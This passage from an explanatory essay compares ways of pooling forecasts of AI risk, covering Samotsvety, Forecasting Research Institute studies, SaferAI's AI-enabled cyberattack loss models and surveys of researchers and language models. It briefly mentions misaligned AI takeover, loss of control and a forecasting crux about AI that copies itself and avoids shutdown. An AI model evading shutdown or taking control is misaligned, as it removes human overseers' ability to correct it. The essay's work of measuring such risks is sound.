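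The choice of members matters more. The members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism gave about the same chance of AGI by 2100 as the whole team, but much lower estimates of catastrophe. Lifland calculated their figures separately to address the worry that the group shared a bias, and he acknowledged that recruiting through social connections had tilted the team towards the movement. Only three of these members' answers remain after the rule drops two, so the exact size of the difference means little, though its direction is believable.

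Even 23% is nearly four times the 6% from Good Judgment's panel, which answered a very similar question. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since Samotsvety's question covered any existential catastrophe from AI and the superforecasters' covered only loss of control. Lifland attributed most of the risk to misaligned takeover but said the rest was not negligible. Neither the wording nor the pooling rule is likely to explain the full gap between 6% and 38%.

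A reader asked why a team of good forecasters put the risk at 25% when Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put what looked like a similar risk at 2–2.5%. Lifland answered that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report. He also ranked his team's pooled forecasts above those of superforecasters, while admitting that he was biased. His evidence came from questions that resolved within months. He said that he and two teammates had taken three of the top four places on a forecasting site, ahead of every superforecaster there, and he cited cases where superforecasters had been overconfident, including an 84% forecast that Russia would not invade Ukraine. Another commenter replied that anyone can find a few bad misses by a good group, and that a proper comparison would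 need questions chosen in advance.

The wide ranges are a reason for caution. Lifland estimated a 35% chance of takeover but said that with more thought he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%, a range nearly as wide as the spread of his whole team's estimates.

### What dropping the extremes does

Samotsvety's practice of dropping the highest and lowest forecasts came from its work on nuclear war, where it had a much larger effect. In March 2022, Samotsvety estimated the risk that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion in the next month at 24 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). With the highest and lowest forecasts included, the estimate was 3.1. The highest forecast, 112.5 micromorts, was less than five times the pooled estimate of 24, while the lowest, 0.0001, was 240,000 times smaller than that estimate. Because the forecasts were combined with a geometric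 mean, dropping one from each end removed a much larger downward pull than upward pull.

Samotsvety (2022) updated the nuclear forecast in October and this time published all seven forecasters' answers. The forecast had three steps: Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month (5.3%), nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within a month of that (2.5%), and a nuclear weapon hits London within another month (14%). As a check, the team also asked directly for the chance that London would be hit in October.

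| What is pooled | Rule | Chance that London is hit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Arithmetic mean | 0.20% |
| Direct answers (published figure) | Geometric mean of odds without highest and lowest | 0.066% |
| Direct answers | Geometric mean of odds, all seven | 0.020% |
| Answers to each step, then multiplied (published figure) | Geometric mean of odds without highest and lowest | 0.019% |
| Each forecaster's own product | Geometric mean of odds without highest and lowest | 0.012% |

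The rows not marked "published figure" are new calculations. The last row assumes that the seven forecasters appear in the same order under every question, which seems to be the case. For example, the step estimates listed second multiply to 0.054%, and the direct answer listed second is 0.056%.

On that assumption, trimming each step separately discarded some odd combinations of answers. One forecaster gave the highest estimate for the conflict spreading (30%) and the lowest for London being hit (0.2%), and both were dropped. The most sceptical forecaster's first two answers were dropped, but their 5% for London was kept because others gave lower estimates. Only three of the seven forecasters had all their answers counted.

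Samotsvety warned that extreme answers still affect the result even though the rule drops them. In its example, five answers of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 pool to 10. Without the 0.1, the rule drops the 1 instead and the result is 31.6. Similarly, without the forecaster who answered 1 in 100 million, the published London figure would have been 0.096% instead of 0.066%. Trimming therefore limits how far an extreme forecaster can pull the result, but leaves them about as much influence as anyone else on that side of the middle. With seven people, that is still a lot of influence, as the team recognised when it said it was working on adding more forecasts. It had already corrected its figures the day after publication because of an aggregation error.

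The direct estimate was more than three times the multiplied one. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the forecast, thought the multiplied one should have been higher, because the chain allowed up to a month between steps and so covered slower escalations that the question about October left out. He considered a threefold gap fairly normal for events below 1% and said he would give more weight to the multiplied figure. A colleague was uneasy about multiplying because forecasters know something about the present situation but very little about a world in which someone has already broken the nuclear taboo. Estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise requires the same kind of judgement, about a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters' median fell proportionally more on this premise than on any other, from 13.5% to 5%.

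## Expert panels and risk models, 2024–2026

Good Judgment and Samotsvety each combined a divided panel's estimates into one figure per question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited two groups that disagreed, reported a separate median for each, and looked for evidence that would change their minds.

### Two groups, two medians

The institute ran this "adversarial collaboration" for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics about AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent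 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The last two columns below are new arithmetic. The institute published no merged figure.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Arithmetic mean of the two | Geometric mean of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
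| AI better than people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

One mean is six times the other for catastrophe by 2100, but the means are the same for the two questions on which the groups roughly agree. The groups expected equally powerful AI this century but disagreed about what it would do and how soon. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

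A combined estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 would have depended heavily on how many people were recruited from each group. Adding eleven more sceptics with the same median would lower the mean of the group medians, weighted by group size, from 10.1% to 6.7%. The median of all 22 participants would be no more robust. If every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant, the overall median would be halfway between the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant, the two people least typical of their groups.

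The discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups. They could summarise each other's arguments well, and many participants whose forecasts changed did not attribute the change to anything they had heard during the project. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### What would change a forecast

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100 the most. To measure a crux, a forecaster needs three probabilities: that the event happens, that catastrophe follows if it does, and that catastrophe follows if it doesn't. The invented numbers below illustrate this with an event like the one in one of the study's strongest cruxes, whether an evaluation group such as METR will find that AI can copy itself and avoid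 being shut down.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the capability by 2030 | 60% | 20% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 22% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they don't | 17% | 0.025% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The two forecasters are now 19.9 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to 21.5 points if evaluators find the capability and narrow to 17.0 if they don't. The expected gap is 0.2 points smaller than the current one using the concerned forecaster's probability of that finding, and 2.0 points smaller using the sceptic's. Using 40%, halfway between their probabilities, makes it 1.1 points smaller, or about 5% of the current gap. Measuring disagreement can therefore require combining the two sides' probabilities.

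The institute expected one of its top cruxes to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%, and the invented numbers were chosen to match that result. Most of the disagreement about 2100 will therefore probably remain whatever happens by 2030, at least on the questions this group came up with.

Nobody can add up the effects of several cruxes, because the institute did not ask how they were correlated. If evaluators find power-seeking AI, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI, so the second discovery would change forecasts less than it would alone. The institute listed this as an open problem. It also found that whether their peers changed their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups. That is a reason to count eleven like-minded forecasts as fewer than eleven independent pieces of evidence, whichever rule combines them.

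The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, the kind that premise chains use, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped with forecasting. In the forum discussion, one commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade good forecasters is strong evidence against it. Another pointed out that the concerned group's summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. This is Soares's version of the chain, in which each extra step raises the risk. The sceptics' doubts about long arguments apply to that version as well, so they don't settle whether the chain should list what catastrophe requires or what avoiding it requires.

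### Trees of questions

In *Conditional Trees*, a related study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks out of forecasting questions. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its purpose was to find questions that would resolve sooner than its "ultimate question", whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and whose answers would be informative about it.

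Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then opened the ultimate question to the public, along with the four most informative indicators and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the chance of the ultimate outcome if an indicator event happens and if it doesn't. The pair therefore includes a separate risk estimate for each case, whereas Carlsmith's chain counts no risk from scenarios in which a premise is false.

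This makes the order of pooling less important when an indicator is weak. In the invented example above, averaging the two forecasters' answers to each of the three questions and then combining them gives 9.6%, while averaging their overall forecasts gives 10.1%. The concerned forecaster gives one branch a higher probability than the sceptic does and the other a lower one, but is far more worried on both, so the errors from averaging nearly cancel. With Carlsmith's nine reviewers, the choice of order changed the result by a factor of two.

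### SaferAI's models of cyber harm

The next exercises do multiply estimates, but the harm they model is far short of existential catastrophe. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has modelled annual financial losses from cyberattacks that use AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

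Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and taking control of an administrator's account. Estimates for a world without useful AI come mostly from past incidents. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular hacking task but nothing harder.

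SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine models, in which a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. Each expert was asked for up to 50 sets of numbers, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each set contained a best guess, a low and a high value, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The study used a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see how the others answered, and then answer again. In this study, they also met between rounds in an online workshop run by superforecasters.

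SaferAI pooled the experts' answers in two ways. For the workshop, it summarised the first-round answers by their medians to limit the effect of outliers. For the final result, it fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answer on each factor. It then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values, repeating this many times.

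SaferAI therefore multiplied each expert's answers together before pooling the results, and gave each expert equal weight. Bates did the reverse, and his random draws erased the covariance that SaferAI's method keeps. The mean of SaferAI's simulated results is the arithmetic mean of the experts' expected losses.

The models still lose the links between one expert's estimates, as in the MTAIR example of fast and slow progress. The computer draws an expert's number of attackers and success rate separately, even if that expert thinks the two rise together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that more people would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often, and that their models leave this out.

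They handle other kinds of dependence by conditioning. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, which is enough if an attacker who fails at one step never reaches the next. This is a simplification, since the cyber report also says attackers may repeat a tactic or use tactics in a different order. All the answers for a given score on the hacking tasks assume the same level of AI, so the score acts as a common cause. The team considered copulas, functions that link distributions without explaining why they move together, but left them out for simplicity.

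### Best guesses and long tails

Neither SaferAI paper compares its pooling rule with another in its main text, but the published results show that the choice matters. In the ransomware model, the experts' distribution of total risk is so skewed that its mean, which the chart shows as a bar, is higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Using the median would have made the bar much lower.

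Murray and colleagues did not multiply the experts' best guesses, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which is lower than the mean when the possible values stretch much further upwards than downwards. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution whose mean is (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6. With a low of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a high of 120, the mean is 35. For three factors with these values, the product of the means is 5.4 times the product of the best guesses.

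Bates had argued that allowing for uncertainty lowers a chain estimate. Here it raises the estimate, because the best guesses were lower than the means. It is unknown whether the same is true of Carlsmith's reviewers, because he asked them for one number per premise without specifying whether it should be a mean or a most likely value.

The nine experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually state a wide range, and the team measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They measure agreement with the group rather than accuracy, but they are a reason to be wary of giving more weight to experts who say they are sure.

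### Language models as panellists

Collecting fifty sets of estimates per expert took weeks or months, so SaferAI did not do this again for the other eight models. Instead, it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, where both kinds of panel answered, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied. If attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower even with identical probabilities. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the risk was higher than the language model's, by more than a factor of ten in the largest case. Part of that gap must come from using the mean, because the human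 distribution has the longer tail.

It is less clear how the invented experts' estimates were pooled. The methodology paper describes taking the arithmetic mean of the five answers to each question, while the cyber report describes drawing from one expert at a time. If the answers were averaged first, the two panels differ in pooling order as well as membership. The effect is probably small because the invented experts varied less than the real ones.

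In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the modelled expected loss is lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would create friction for attackers. The language model also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates for a world without AI, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

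### One question and no premises

Surveys that ask for a single overall probability, with no premise estimates to multiply, show how much the averaging rule matters. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In two 2026 studies, researchers asked other groups much the same question.

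| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | About 50% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The researchers' mean, 16.2%, is 3.2 times their median, 5%. By coincidence, the products from Carlsmith's nine reviewers have the same ratio, with a mean of 11.2% and a median of 3.5%. As in the 2022 tournament, some very high answers among many low ones are enough to raise the mean well above the median. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, and the other half contribute at least 13.7.

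The middle 90% of the answers range from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered zero or a number that rounds to zero. A geometric mean of odds would again depend on which value replaced the zeros.

The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience answered in bands, and the median was in the band from 40% to 60%. The mean and the median agree because the answers are balanced around the middle of the scale, but that doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. The choice of respondents affects it far more than the choice of average, and people who go to an event about AI risk are a self-selected group. The wording also differed slightly from the 2023 survey.

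Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, word for word, five times each and averaged each model's answers. The middle 90% of these averages were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

Some of this agreement comes from averaging each model's answers, whereas each researcher answered only once. Judging by Kauk's reliability figures, the spread would be roughly 6 points if each model had also answered once, still about a quarter of the researchers'. Most of the agreement probably comes from shared training data. About 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models' mean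 and median match because their answers are so similar, and 241 models trained on the same polls should count for much less than 241 separate opinions.

The headline estimate still depends on which models are on the panel. Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, so a panel of expensive models would have produced a higher estimate.

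### Carlsmith's premises since 2023

No one appears to have put Carlsmith's six premises to a new panel of forecasters or language models in 2025 or 2026. Meyer's AMTAIR system extracts his argument from existing text, so it adds no new estimates. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), economists divided the probability of catastrophe into four components of their own, but they knew of no expert estimates for any of them.

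Kauk's poll is the nearest substitute, but it asks a single overall question, so it can't show which premise most affects a model's answer or whether the model's estimates for the premises would multiply to the 10% it gives directly. SaferAI's method of prompting a language model to play several experts could produce estimates for all six premises with little effort. These would probably vary less than those of Carlsmith's reviewers, so the pooling rule would matter less. But the model may have read Carlsmith's report and the published reviews, so some of the agreement could come from repeating their estimates.
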